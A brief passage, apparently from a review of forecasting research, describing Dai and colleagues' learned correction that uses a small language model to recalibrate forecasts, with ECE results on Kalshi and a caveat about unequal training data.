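Dai and colleagues' own method lets the correction depend on the question. They used outcomes and the spread of human forecasts to train a small language model that reads the question and the first forecast and produces a new one. On Kalshi it lowered the ECE to 0.059 for Qwen3-32B and 0.061 for Qwen3-8B. It learned from 7,824 resolved questions, compared with 1,917 for the simpler corrections, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Few people who pool forecasts will have that many resolved questions.
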